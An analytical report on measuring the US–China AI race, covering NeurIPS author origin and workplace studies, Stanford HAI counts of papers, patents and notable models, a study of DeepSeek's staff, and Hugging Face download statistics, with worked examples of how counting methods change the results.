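Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI researchers, so anyone counting them must first decide who qualifies. The best-known studies count researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference. The newest, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), was the first in its series to find more of these researchers working in China than in the United States.

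MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, started the series by tracking authors from the 2019 conference and continued it with those from 2022. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Carnegie China, a research center of the Carnegie Endowment, repeated the study with authors from the 2025 conference, using the same method to keep the results comparable.

### How the study works

1. Carnegie started with all 5,823 papers that NeurIPS accepted for 2025, which had 25,677 authors.
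2. It took a sample of 40 percent of the authors. The exact number was 10,280, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).
3. For each author, it recorded the country of the first degree (origin) and the country of the current employer or university (workplace).
4. It calculated what share of the sample came from each country and what share worked there. Matching origins with workplaces also gave a retention rate, which is the share of a country's graduates who work in that country.

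The third step takes the most work. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes how MacroPolo's staff did it for the 2019 conference. They picked 175 papers at random and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and on personal and university websites. Carnegie used AI tools to handle about fifteen times as many people.

The studies call these authors "elite" or "top-tier," but the group is not especially small. NeurIPS accepted 21.6 percent of submissions in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo therefore treats these authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

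### What China's 41 percent is made of

All figures in this table are percentages of NeurIPS authors.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 11 | 27 | 41 |
| Work in the United States | 59 | 46 | 34 |
| Chinese origin | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| Share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 34–37 | 57 | 69 |
| Share of authors working in the United States who are of Chinese origin | 27 | 38 | 42 |

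The 2019 column combines Sheehan and Zhuang's figures with those in MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). Most of the other figures are Carnegie's. The 38 percent figure is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and adding the four-point rise Carnegie reported gives 42 percent.

Fewer than one in twenty elite AI researchers working in China took their first degree elsewhere. In 2025, 57 percent of the authors had a first degree from China, and 69 percent of those worked there. This group made up about 39 percent of all authors, out of the 41 percent who worked in China.

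By contrast, about two thirds of the elite researchers in the United States earned their first degree abroad. Only 13 percent of the authors had an American first degree, and 89 percent of them stayed, so they account for about 12 of the country's 34 percentage points. Researchers with foreign first degrees make up the other 22. More of the elite researchers in the United States had a first degree from China than from an American university.

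American institutions also relied on foreigners in 2019, when about two thirds of their authors had first degrees from other countries. The number of those authors who come from China has changed since then.

China's share of the workforce rose by 13 to 14 points between 2022 and 2025. About half of the increase came from a larger proportion of its graduates staying to work in China. If China's retention rate had risen as it did while its share of graduates stayed halfway between its 2022 and 2025 levels, its share of the workforce would have grown by about 6 points. The other 7 or so points came from China producing a larger share of the world's NeurIPS authors.

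Carnegie suggests two reasons more of them stay. Jobs are easier to find in China's booming AI industry, and tighter American visa rules make it harder to leave, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. The shares alone can't show which reason matters more.

### The net gain is not a yearly flow

The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures almost certainly don't measure migration during a single year, although the wording suggests that they do. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal place, which is precise enough to check.

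| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace share | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Authors in the sample who work there | 3,516 | 4,174 |
| Reported net gain or loss | +2,145 | −1,729 |
| Authors who must have originated there | 1,371 | 5,903 |
| As a share of the sample | 13.3% | 57.4% |
| Origin share that Carnegie reports | 13% | 57% |

The last two rows agree for both countries, so the net gain is the number of sampled authors who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. A professor who moved from Beijing to Boston in 1998 counts as much as a student who arrived last summer. Economists would call this a stock, the accumulated result of decades of moves, and it could stay large for years after people stopped moving.

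The figures also cover only the sampled authors. Scaled up to all 25,677 authors at the conference, the American gain would be about 5,400 and the Chinese loss about 4,300.

China still loses more elite researchers than it gains, but the net loss has shrunk relative to the number it produces. In 2022, 46 percent of authors came from China and 27 percent worked there, a net loss equal to about 41 percent of the researchers China had produced. By 2025, that share had fallen to about 29 percent.

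### Sampling error and bias

With 10,280 people in the sample, chance has little effect on the main shares. For a share near 41 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 10,280), or just under one percentage point. The 2019 study had only 675 people, so the margin on its American share was nearly four points.

The true margin of error for 2025 could be somewhat larger or smaller. If Carnegie picked whole papers, as MacroPolo did in 2019, the sample contains many groups of co-authors from the same university, which makes it less informative than a sample of 10,280 independent people. But the sample also includes 40 percent of the whole population, which makes it more precise than the formula assumes. Either way, China's lead of more than six points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

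The ratios are much less reliable. Carnegie reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China in 2025, down from 46 in 2022. The 2025 ratio implies that the sample included only about 50 US-origin researchers working in China. If the 2022 sample was as small as the 2019 one, the 2022 ratio depended on two or three people. The drop may therefore mean very little.

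A bigger sample also doesn't correct errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose one in ten authors in China had no findable profile and dropped out of the sample, while everyone else stayed in. Then a measured Chinese share of 40.6 percent would mean a true share of about 43 percent, an error more than twice the sampling margin.

Differences this large do seem to occur. 凤凰网 reports that The Economist also analyzed the authors at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 51 percent had started out in China, six points below Carnegie's figure for origin. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the magazine's measure as where researchers "began their careers." That may differ from where they took their first degree, so both figures could be right.

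The published figures for 2022 also differ. Sheehan and Zhuang put 42 percent of that year's authors in the United States and 28 percent in China, an American lead of 14 points, while Carnegie gives 46 and 27 percent, a lead of 19 points. Either lead is consistent with China overtaking the United States by 2025, but the larger one implies a faster change.

Part of such a difference could come from how a study defines a workplace. MacroPolo's 2020 report used the location of an institution's headquarters for some figures and the researcher's physical location for others. According to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, most of the top AI researchers in Europe who work outside universities work for American companies, for example at Google's laboratories in London and Zurich. Researchers at those laboratories would count toward the United States by headquarters, but toward Britain or Switzerland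 by location.

Kaiming He's career shows how much the definition matters for China. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his co-authors wrote the paper on ResNet, a way of building very deep neural networks that nearly every current AI model uses. Nature found it was the most cited paper of this century. Counting by location would credit the paper to China, while counting by the employer's headquarters would credit it to the United States. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, so a new study would place him in the United States by either method, though a count by origin would still place him in China.

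Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) collected the authors' institutions from every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, rather than from a sample. They too found that Chinese and American institutions accounted for a large part of the authorships, and they named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. This method removes sampling error and most of the guesswork about where authors work, but it can't show where they went to college.

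### A smaller share of a bigger conference

The American share of authors fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2025, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of the researchers left, because NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Multiplying the share of authors working in each country by the number of accepted papers gives a rough estimate of how the number of authors there changed.

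| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Papers × US workplace share | 843 | 1,239 | 1,991 |
| Papers × Chinese workplace share | 157 | 724 | 2,364 |

By this measure, the number of elite researchers rose by about 60 percent in the United States and more than tripled in China over three years. The calculation assumes that the number of authors grew in proportion to the number of papers. If the number of authors per paper also rose, both increases were larger.

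Some of the growth may also reflect lower standards for acceptance. A conference that accepts twice as many papers may be accepting some it would have rejected before, so an author in 2025 is not necessarily as distinguished as one in 2022. The field itself has grown enormously too, and these counts can't separate the two effects. The comparison between countries is more reliable than the growth figures, as long as any drop in standards affected both countries' authors about equally.

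### Are half of AI researchers Chinese?

Huang's claim that half of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese," or are "in China," is true on some definitions and false on others.

Counting elite researchers by origin, his claim was nearly right when he made it in spring 2025. The most recent figures then came from the 2022 conference, where MacroPolo found that 47 percent of authors were of Chinese origin. The share is 57 percent in Carnegie's new study and 51 percent in The Economist's, so his claim now somewhat understates it.

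About 27 percent of the 2022 authors worked in China, rising to 41 percent in 2025, and no country employs half of these researchers.

These studies used the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for nationality, which is what most people would probably understand by "are Chinese." The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but went to college at Princeton, so the studies would count her as American. A Korean who went to college in Beijing would count as Chinese. Many Chinese students go abroad for their first degrees, so the share of researchers born in China could be higher than 57 percent. The share who are still Chinese citizens could be lower, because some have taken other nationalities.

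Huang was also talking about all AI researchers, not just the top fifth. For that larger group, the answer depends even more on who counts as a researcher.

### Why Stanford puts the United States first

Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 report that the United States is home to "more AI talent than any other country." This seems to contradict Carnegie, but Stanford's figures don't compare the United States with China.

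The counts come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI researchers and developers by what they produce, such as papers, datasets and models. Zeki found 220,520 in the United States in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. China is missing from the list. The chapter's text explains that Zeki "identifies talent outside of China," but the summary at the front, which journalists quoted, omits this qualification. The data support the claim that the United States has the most AI talent outside China. It might also have the most in the world under Zeki's definition, but the data can't show whether it does.

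Other headcounts use other definitions, and the totals differ enormously.

| Source of the count | Who counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | Authors at one selective conference | 41% | 34% |
| Digital Science | "Active" AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| Zeki | People with visible AI output | Not covered | 220,520 |

Digital Science, a company that sells data on research, counts more than three times as many active researchers in China as in the United States, according to 凤凰网. City AM adds that China has more than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The company's database covers research publications, so the count presumably leaves out people who build AI products without publishing. Zeki counts almost sixteen times as many people in the United States as Digital Science does, so comparing Zeki's American total with Digital Science's Chinese one would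 be misleading.

An even wider definition would include people who do no research. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) examined a sample of 1.6 million people in 31 countries who fit other studies' definitions of the "AI talent pool". It divided them into people in non-technical roles, software developers, and specialists in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind current models. A country with many people in non-technical roles, such as sales, could rank high in the whole pool but low in specialists.

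Another method is to count degrees, which indicates future supply more than the size of today's workforce. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), China awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, and its numbers are growing faster. Nearly half of those who earn such doctorates in the United States are not American citizens, so the US supply depends heavily on whether they stay.

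### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

Most Chinese-origin AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 sample who were studying or working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, six were still completing their training, and the rest were split almost evenly between companies and university professorships.

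Because the sample was only 100, the true retention rate could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 92 percent. Even 80 percent would be high for those six years, when the United States restricted student visas and prosecuted a number of Chinese researchers, often unsuccessfully, and the pandemic cut off most travel. Sheehan told KrASIA that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well the country had done.

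A headcount gives every departure the same weight, but some of these ten mattered more than others. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Another also founded a startup, two took senior AI positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

The 87 percent figure covers only people who had already moved to the United States by 2019. In that year, 56 percent of all Chinese-origin authors were in the United States, and Carnegie's figures imply that this share had fallen to about 25 percent by 2025. Both findings can be true because the number of Chinese-origin authors has grown so fast. Most of the 2025 group are new to the conference, and a majority of these newcomers never left China or went back early in their careers.

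Even so, the number of Chinese-origin authors in the United States has probably more than tripled since 2019, judging by the growth in papers. They made up about 15 percent of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 and about 14 percent in 2025. The American share of authors has fallen mainly because American-trained researchers and those from other countries now make up a much smaller part of the conference.

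Stanford's mobility data come closest to measuring actual moves from year to year. The net inflow of people with AI skills to the United States, as a twelve-month average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so only slightly more people arrived than left. These data also come from Zeki, so they may reflect the moves of Indians, Germans and Canadians more than those of Chinese researchers. The drop is therefore not evidence that Chinese researchers in particular have stopped coming.

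This dependence also makes the American position vulnerable to policy. In 2020, MacroPolo calculated that the United States would lose 29 percent of its elite researchers if every Chinese-origin researcher there had to go home. With the 2025 figures, it would lose about 42 percent. Its share of the total would fall from 34 to 20 percent, and China's would rise to 55 percent. Nobody is proposing this, but the calculation illustrates how much of the American total depends on Chinese researchers being able and willing to stay.

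### The people behind DeepSeek's models

Studies of a single company can cover people who never publish at NeurIPS. The Hoover Institution study that Rogelberg cited, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), covers the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a public catalog that links authors to their publications and institutions, and found a usable history of affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Most of the 49 with an American affiliation had spent just one year in the United States.

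An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, including the one on DeepSeek V4, and brought the total to 356 people. The share with careers entirely in China hardly changed, at 53.5 percent (145 of 271). Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

The Hoover study concludes that American institutions "train researchers who leave," but it covered only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. That selection made it almost inevitable that most of them had gone back to China. Someone who moved from Beijing to California and stayed at Google would not be on the list. Sheehan and Zhuang instead selected people who were in the United States in 2019 and found that most had stayed. Only their approach can estimate how many Chinese researchers the United States keeps.

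Some catalog entries also seem to mix up people who share a name. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and a firm called Health First among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, moving between China and the United States several times, though his known career has been in China. Errors like these add foreign affiliations to people who never left, so the true share of purely home-trained staff is probably higher than 55 percent.

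They also cast doubt on another of Hoover's findings, that the authors with American ties are the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations in the 2026 update. When a catalog merges two people into one profile, that profile gets both people's institutions and citations. Some of the apparent benefit of American experience could come from merged profiles.

Not all of these people were researchers. The DeepSeek V3 paper credited 197 people, but it listed 30 of them under data annotation, which means labeling and checking training examples, and 17 under business and compliance. The 31 people who appear on every paper are arguably a better guide to who designed the models. Only ten of them had purely Chinese careers, a smaller proportion than in the whole group, so foreign experience was more common in this core group, unless name errors account for the difference.

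### Researchers who never appear at NeurIPS

Studies of conference authors miss researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest models, so the people who do that work can't publish much about it. If American companies have become more secretive than Chinese ones, the American share of NeurIPS authors would fall even if nobody changed jobs.

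The ranking of institutions is consistent with this. Google was first in 2022, and Peking University was first in 2025. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) puts Tsinghua alongside Peking University at the top. Google is probably publishing less and Chinese universities have probably grown, but the ranking can't show how much each contributed to the change.

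A small number of uncounted researchers could change the result. By where authors work, China leads the United States by 6.4 percentage points, or about 1,640 of the 25,677 authors. If American companies employ 1,640 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies do, the two countries are level. This is quite possible given how many people the leading American laboratories employ, but no one has counted their unpublished researchers, and DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors also have staff who don't publish at NeurIPS.

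The studies also leave out most of the engineers who keep thousands of chips running together or prepare the training data, though a frontier model depends on them as much as on new ideas. The people who build such models may also have different backgrounds from the conference authors. The Economist found that 15 percent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, about 42 percent took their first degree in China. Meta may differ from OpenAI, since a leaked list suggested that half of the original members of its superintelligence laboratory came from China.

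Finally, every author counts equally, whether a student who ran some of the experiments or the person whose idea it was. MacroPolo tried to address this by looking separately at roughly the top 2 percent of AI researchers. Its study of the 2018 conference found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9 percent of the most elite work, compared with about 25 percent in the tier below (MacroPolo, 2019). By 2022, Chinese researchers made up 26 percent of the most elite group and Americans 28 percent, according to MIT Technology Review (2024).

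This may explain how the White House could write in January 2025 that the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers," when China already led by a wide margin among all NeurIPS authors. MacroPolo described the United States as "far and away" the leading place to work for the top 2 percent in 2022. But that year the United States was also well ahead of China as a place to work for researchers across the whole conference, and by 2025 it had lost that broader lead.

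## Counting papers, patents and notable models

The number of researchers in a country matters mainly because of what they produce. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, China leads in AI papers and patents, and the United States leads in notable AI models. But these totals depend a good deal on the rules for assigning each item to a country and for deciding what counts as an AI patent or a notable model.

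### How Stanford counts papers

Stanford starts with OpenAlex, a free catalog of more than 260 million research publications. It runs an automatic classifier on the titles and abstracts of English-language records that OpenAlex labels as computer science. The classifier looks for direct mentions of about 2,400 AI topics and for words with related meanings, then discards topics that don't fit the rest of the text. For 2024 it found about 258,000 AI publications, or 41 percent of all computer science publications in the catalog.

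This count leaves out papers in Chinese, so it probably undercounts China. It also leaves out research that uses AI in fields outside computer science, which could favor either country. A preprint counts as much as an article in a leading journal.

Stanford assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions. If a paper doesn't name the institutions, OpenAlex may infer them from the authors' other recent work. If that fails, the country is listed as "unknown," which happened much more often in 2024 than in 2023. The 2023 figures here come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

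| Share of AI publications | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China, leaving out unknown | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, leaving out unknown | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Neither country's share of AI papers changed much in one year if papers whose country is unknown are left out. With those papers included, China seems to have lost almost a quarter of its share, but Stanford thinks the jump in their number probably reflects a change in the catalog's data. China published about 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States in 2024, assuming that the papers whose country is unknown come from the same mix of countries as the rest. That is a big assumption because they make up nearly two fifths of the total.

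### Full and fractional counting

When people in two countries write a paper together, Stanford gives each country one full count, no matter how many of the authors work there. This is called full counting. The alternative, fractional counting, splits each paper among countries according to how many of its authors work in each.

Suppose there are ten papers. Four have authors only in China and two have authors only in the United States. The other four are joint papers, each with three authors in China and one in the United States.

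| Method | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one author in the country | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Share of all full counts | 8 of 14 (57%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Fractional counting | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

China's lead is 20, 14 or 40 percentage points, depending on the method. If each joint paper instead had three American authors and one Chinese author, the first two rows would stay the same, but fractional counting would give each country five papers.

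Stanford's shares of all publications add up to 100 percent, so they seem to use the method in the second row. Its figures for the most-cited papers use the method in the first row. Stanford doesn't publish fractional counts, so it's hard to say which country full counting favors in practice.

### The most-cited papers

China also leads in total citations. Its papers received 20.6 percent of all citations to AI papers from 2024, compared with 12.6 percent for American papers. But China published many more papers. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers shows that the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The ratio was almost the same for 2023. China Daily's claim that China's papers had more citations than America's was true only of the total.

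Stanford also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year. It takes the top 150 from OpenAlex and narrows them down by hand, using other citation databases.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an American institution | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| With a Chinese institution | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| By companies alone | 17 | 19 | 7 | 6 |

The American lead in the top 100 papers shrank from 31 papers to five in three years. This is better evidence that China is catching up than its total output, because a country can't get into the top 100 just by publishing many minor papers.

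Stanford counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top papers in 2024. Some of these probably also have authors in mainland China and are already among the 41. If at least six have no mainland authors, China and Hong Kong together had more top papers than the United States.

Full counting affects this list even more than the overall totals because so many top papers are international. The ten countries and territories in Stanford's 2024 chart together have 155 counts for 100 papers. Stanford also assigns organizations on this list to the country of their headquarters, so it would credit a paper like ResNet to the United States.

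Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the 2024 list may change. Such changes have made little difference to the national totals in the past. The American count for 2022, for example, fell from 59 to 58 between the two editions.

### Who gets credit for a patent

Stanford finds AI patents in a European Patent Office database by keywords and by the technical categories that patent offices assign. It counts only granted patents, and an invention patented in several countries counts once, for the country whose office granted a patent first. The inventor's nationality and workplace don't matter, so an American company's invention counts as Chinese if China's office was the first to grant it a patent. Countries with faster patent offices will therefore get credit for some inventions that slower offices would have granted later.

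By this method, China had 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024, or about 98,000. The United States had 12.1 percent, or about 16,000. The American share peaked at 42.8 percent in 2015.

Incentives to file probably explain part of the difference. Chinese local governments paid companies and universities for patents for many years, and patents can help a Chinese company qualify for a lower tax rate. Rewards like these make it worthwhile to patent minor inventions or to split one invention into several patents. Beijing began phasing out the local payments in 2021. In the United States, filing is expensive, and a 2014 Supreme Court decision made many software inventions harder to patent. Stanford warns that patent standards differ between countries but doesn't adjust its figures for this.

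Many of these patents also have little to do with building frontier models. Stanford's examples include a Chinese patent on using machine learning to divide computing resources among online services and an American patent on mapping natural hazards. Denmark's AI patents are mostly about energy and wind power. South Korea has the most AI patents per person, followed by Luxembourg, which is not a major AI power. A patent total can't show whether China's patents reflect research that makes models better, which the case for China depends on.

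### Where the 69.7 percent comes from

According to Stanford HAI's 2025 report, China accounted for 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents granted in 2023. The American share that year was 14.2 percent. Many articles say that China has 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, but the figure covers only those granted in 2023.

The number often appears with the wrong label. The software developer news site daily.dev attributed it to the 2026 report and described it as a share of "global filings." A filing is only an application, which patent offices usually take years to decide on and may reject. The site's summary also used the 2023 figure for China's share of publications, 23.2 percent.

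Jensen Huang's claim in December 2025 that China had published 70 percent of the previous year's AI patents probably has the same origin. If so, his figure was for 2023 rather than 2024, because Stanford had not yet released its 2024 figure, which was slightly higher.

### Citations between patents

A patent cites earlier patents that its invention builds on or must differ from. Analysts often estimate an invention's influence by counting its forward citations, which are citations from later patents. American patents received 51.9 percent of the forward citations to AI patents, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent.

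People often compare these citation figures with China's 74.2 percent share of patents, but the citations are to all patents granted from 2010 to 2024, while the 74.2 percent is for 2024 alone. About ten years ago China's share of new AI patents was below 20 percent, so American patents are older on average and have had more time to collect citations.

Patents also show a strong home bias, mostly citing others from the same country. This can produce a large difference in citations even if there is no difference in quality. Suppose country A has 100 patents with 20 references each, and country B has 400 patents with five references each. Each country's patents make 2,000 references, 80 percent of them to domestic patents. Each country then receives 1,600 citations from home and 400 from abroad, so country A gets half the citations with a fifth of the patents.

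The United States is probably somewhat like country A, because American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about, which leads to long lists of references. Stanford also found that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less. This could mean that American inventors find Chinese work useful, or just that they cite more of everything. Either way, Chinese inventors contribute little to the American 51.9 percent.

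Stanford's figures for uncited patents are a fairer comparison because they adjust for age. For each month after publication, Stanford calculates what share of the still-uncited patents remain uncited through that month, then multiplies these shares together. If 90 percent of patents remained uncited through one period and 80 percent of those through the next, 72 percent would still be uncited. A recent patent counts only for the months it has existed, so China is not penalized for having newer patents.

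An estimated 19 percent of American patents are still uncited after ten years, compared with 44 percent of Chinese, 42 percent of South Korean, 35 percent of European and 32 percent of Japanese patents. The United States is the exception, so at least some of its gap with China is probably due to American citation habits rather than weaker Chinese patents.

### Epoch's list of notable models

For its count of models, Stanford uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which documents the list, a trained model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

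- More than 5,000 citations. An earlier version, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000.
- A training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than one million monthly users.
- The best performance at the time on a task of genuine interest, usually shown by a recognized benchmark.
- Historical significance.
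- Comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch's staff.

The first version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter (2026) counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, using Epoch's list from February 12, 2026. The revised version uses the April 22 list and counts 59 American and 35 Chinese models. The ratio is about 1.7 to 1 in both versions.

Changes over time are less reliable, because Epoch may take months to add less prominent models. The original chapter counted 95 models for 2025, down from 98 in 2024. The revised chapter counts 102, which is an increase, although its text still says that fewer models came out. The 2025 report had counted only 61 models for 2024, of which 40 were American and 15 Chinese. Epoch has since added 37 models for 2024. If many of those were Chinese, China was closer to the United States in 2024 than the early count suggested,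 and comparing that count with the 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025 overstates how quickly China was catching up.

A country gets credit for a model if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there. A mostly American model with one co-author in Beijing therefore counts for both China and the United States. This doesn't seem to happen often. The countries and territories in Stanford's chart have 107 credits for 102 models, so at least five credits are duplicates. Even if all five were China's, removing them would increase the American lead only from 24 models to 29.

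Epoch may also miss some Chinese models, which would be a bigger problem. It finds new models by following the news, the main laboratories and benchmarks, and Stanford warned in 2025 that this method could overlook countries that get less coverage. Epoch has noted that Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically." When it studied how much compute Chinese developers used, it switched to its larger database, which has no notability requirement.

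The count is also higher for companies that release many models. OpenAI had 20 in 2025, Google 14 and Alibaba 11. DeepSeek had only four, though one was R1. The list is better for comparing how many important models each country produces than for deciding which country has the best one.

### If the best laboratories stop publishing

Like counts of NeurIPS authors, counts of papers miss the work that companies keep secret. They therefore measure openness as well as ability, so the United States could seem to decline even while its research improved.

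There is good evidence that companies have become more secretive. They built 93 of the 102 notable models in 2025, but the number of top-100 papers by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Stanford wrote in its 2025 report that many industrial laboratories were publishing less often or giving fewer details. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited AI papers of 2023, but it did not disclose the model's size, training data or hardware.

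Company secrecy could explain most of the American decline up to 2023, if most of the papers that companies held back would have been American. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of top-100 papers written by companies alone fell by ten, and the number they wrote with universities fell by six. The American count fell by 14 over the same period, while China's rose by only one.

Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the change in 2024, because American companies had mostly stopped publishing their best work before then. That year, China gained seven places and the United States lost four, while the number of papers by companies alone fell by just one. China's gain came almost entirely in 2024, and it could still be a fluke, since it is based on only one year and a few papers.

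American companies also still publish a lot. In 2024 they produced about a quarter of the American AI papers for which the type of institution is known, a larger share than in China. Presumably they hold back the results that would help competitors most.

A country's AI research is at least as strong as its published work shows, and it may have secret work as well. China's 41 papers in the top 100 are therefore good evidence that it does a lot of excellent AI research, but not that it has overtaken the United States, because American companies may be keeping much more of their research secret than Chinese ones.

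Papers also come mostly from institutions that don't build frontier models. Universities produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, but only two of the notable models in 2025 came from universities alone. China's academic research can lead to a frontier model only if a company uses the ideas or hires the researchers.

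## Measuring how widely open-weight models are used

A company that sells access to a closed model can see how much customers use it, but a company that publishes a model's weights mostly can't, because people can run the model on their own machines. Stanford HAI's December 2025 brief on Chinese open models noted that, for this reason, no central source has a full picture of how far they have spread. Analysts instead count actions that leave a record, such as downloading a model, publishing a modified version or naming the model in a research paper. People can do all of these without using the model much, or use it heavily without doing any of them.

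### Downloads

A download count records that someone fetched a model's files. The most careful count is in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face. The paper counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which leaves 851,000 models that account for nearly 98 percent of all downloads.

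They assigned each organization's models to the country where it is headquartered. They also took a smaller sample, the 200 most-downloaded models in each week, and paid annotators to record details such as each model's training method. That sample covers 49.6 percent of downloads, but the country shares come from the larger set.

| Developer | Share of downloads since June 2020 | Share for models created August 2024–August 2025 |
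|---|---|---|
| Chinese organizations | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| American organizations | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Individuals with no known affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Organizations in other countries | 16.2% | 9.5% |

China leads the United States in the last column by 1.3 percentage points. These figures cover only models created between August 2024 and August 2025, although Stanford HAI's brief describes them as shares of all Hugging Face downloads in that period. They therefore exclude Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. The longer-term column similarly counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

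Longpre and colleagues left out older models because much of the demand for them comes from automated software. Programmers set up tests that run every time someone changes a program, and a test may download a model just to check that the program can load it. For example, the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, kept downloading OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses.

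A software project might run such a test 200 times a day, while a company might download a different model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to serve five million customers.

| | Downloads in a year | Downloads after the daily limit | People served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | 73,000 | 365 | 0 |
| Company | 1 | 1 | 5 million |

The limit of one download per user per day removes most of the inflation, but the project still has 365 times as many counted downloads as the company. The limit helps even less if the tests run on rented machines that look like different users.

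Leaving out older models probably raises China's share. Before late 2022 the United States had more than 60 percent of downloads, so most of the old models that software still downloads are likely American. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring what people are choosing now, but it also excludes some real use of older American models.

China's lead in the newer models also depended on two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which had about 14 of China's 17 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 alone had 2.8 points, so the United States would have stayed ahead without it.

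The bigger uncertainty is that nearly 58 percent of the downloads in the last column have no country assigned, a share 44 times as large as China's lead. To protect people's privacy, Longpre and colleagues recorded countries only for organizations. People who upload models under their own names therefore count as unaffiliated, whether they live in China or the United States.

Many of the downloads not assigned to a country are of repackaged models. The online group lmstudio-community, for example, publishes other developers' models in compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. It had 16.4 percent of the downloads of newer models, more than any company. A download of a compressed Qwen model from this group apparently counts toward the international share rather than China's. Longpre and colleagues trace such downloads back to the original developer in their charts of change over time,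 but apparently not in the 17.1 and 15.8 percent figures.

If models with no identified country are excluded, China's share of downloads is 40 percent and the United States' is 37 percent. This may help explain why Huxiu puts the Chinese share of a year's downloads at about 41 percent rather than 17 percent. Huxiu could also have measured a later period or credited downloads to the original developers.

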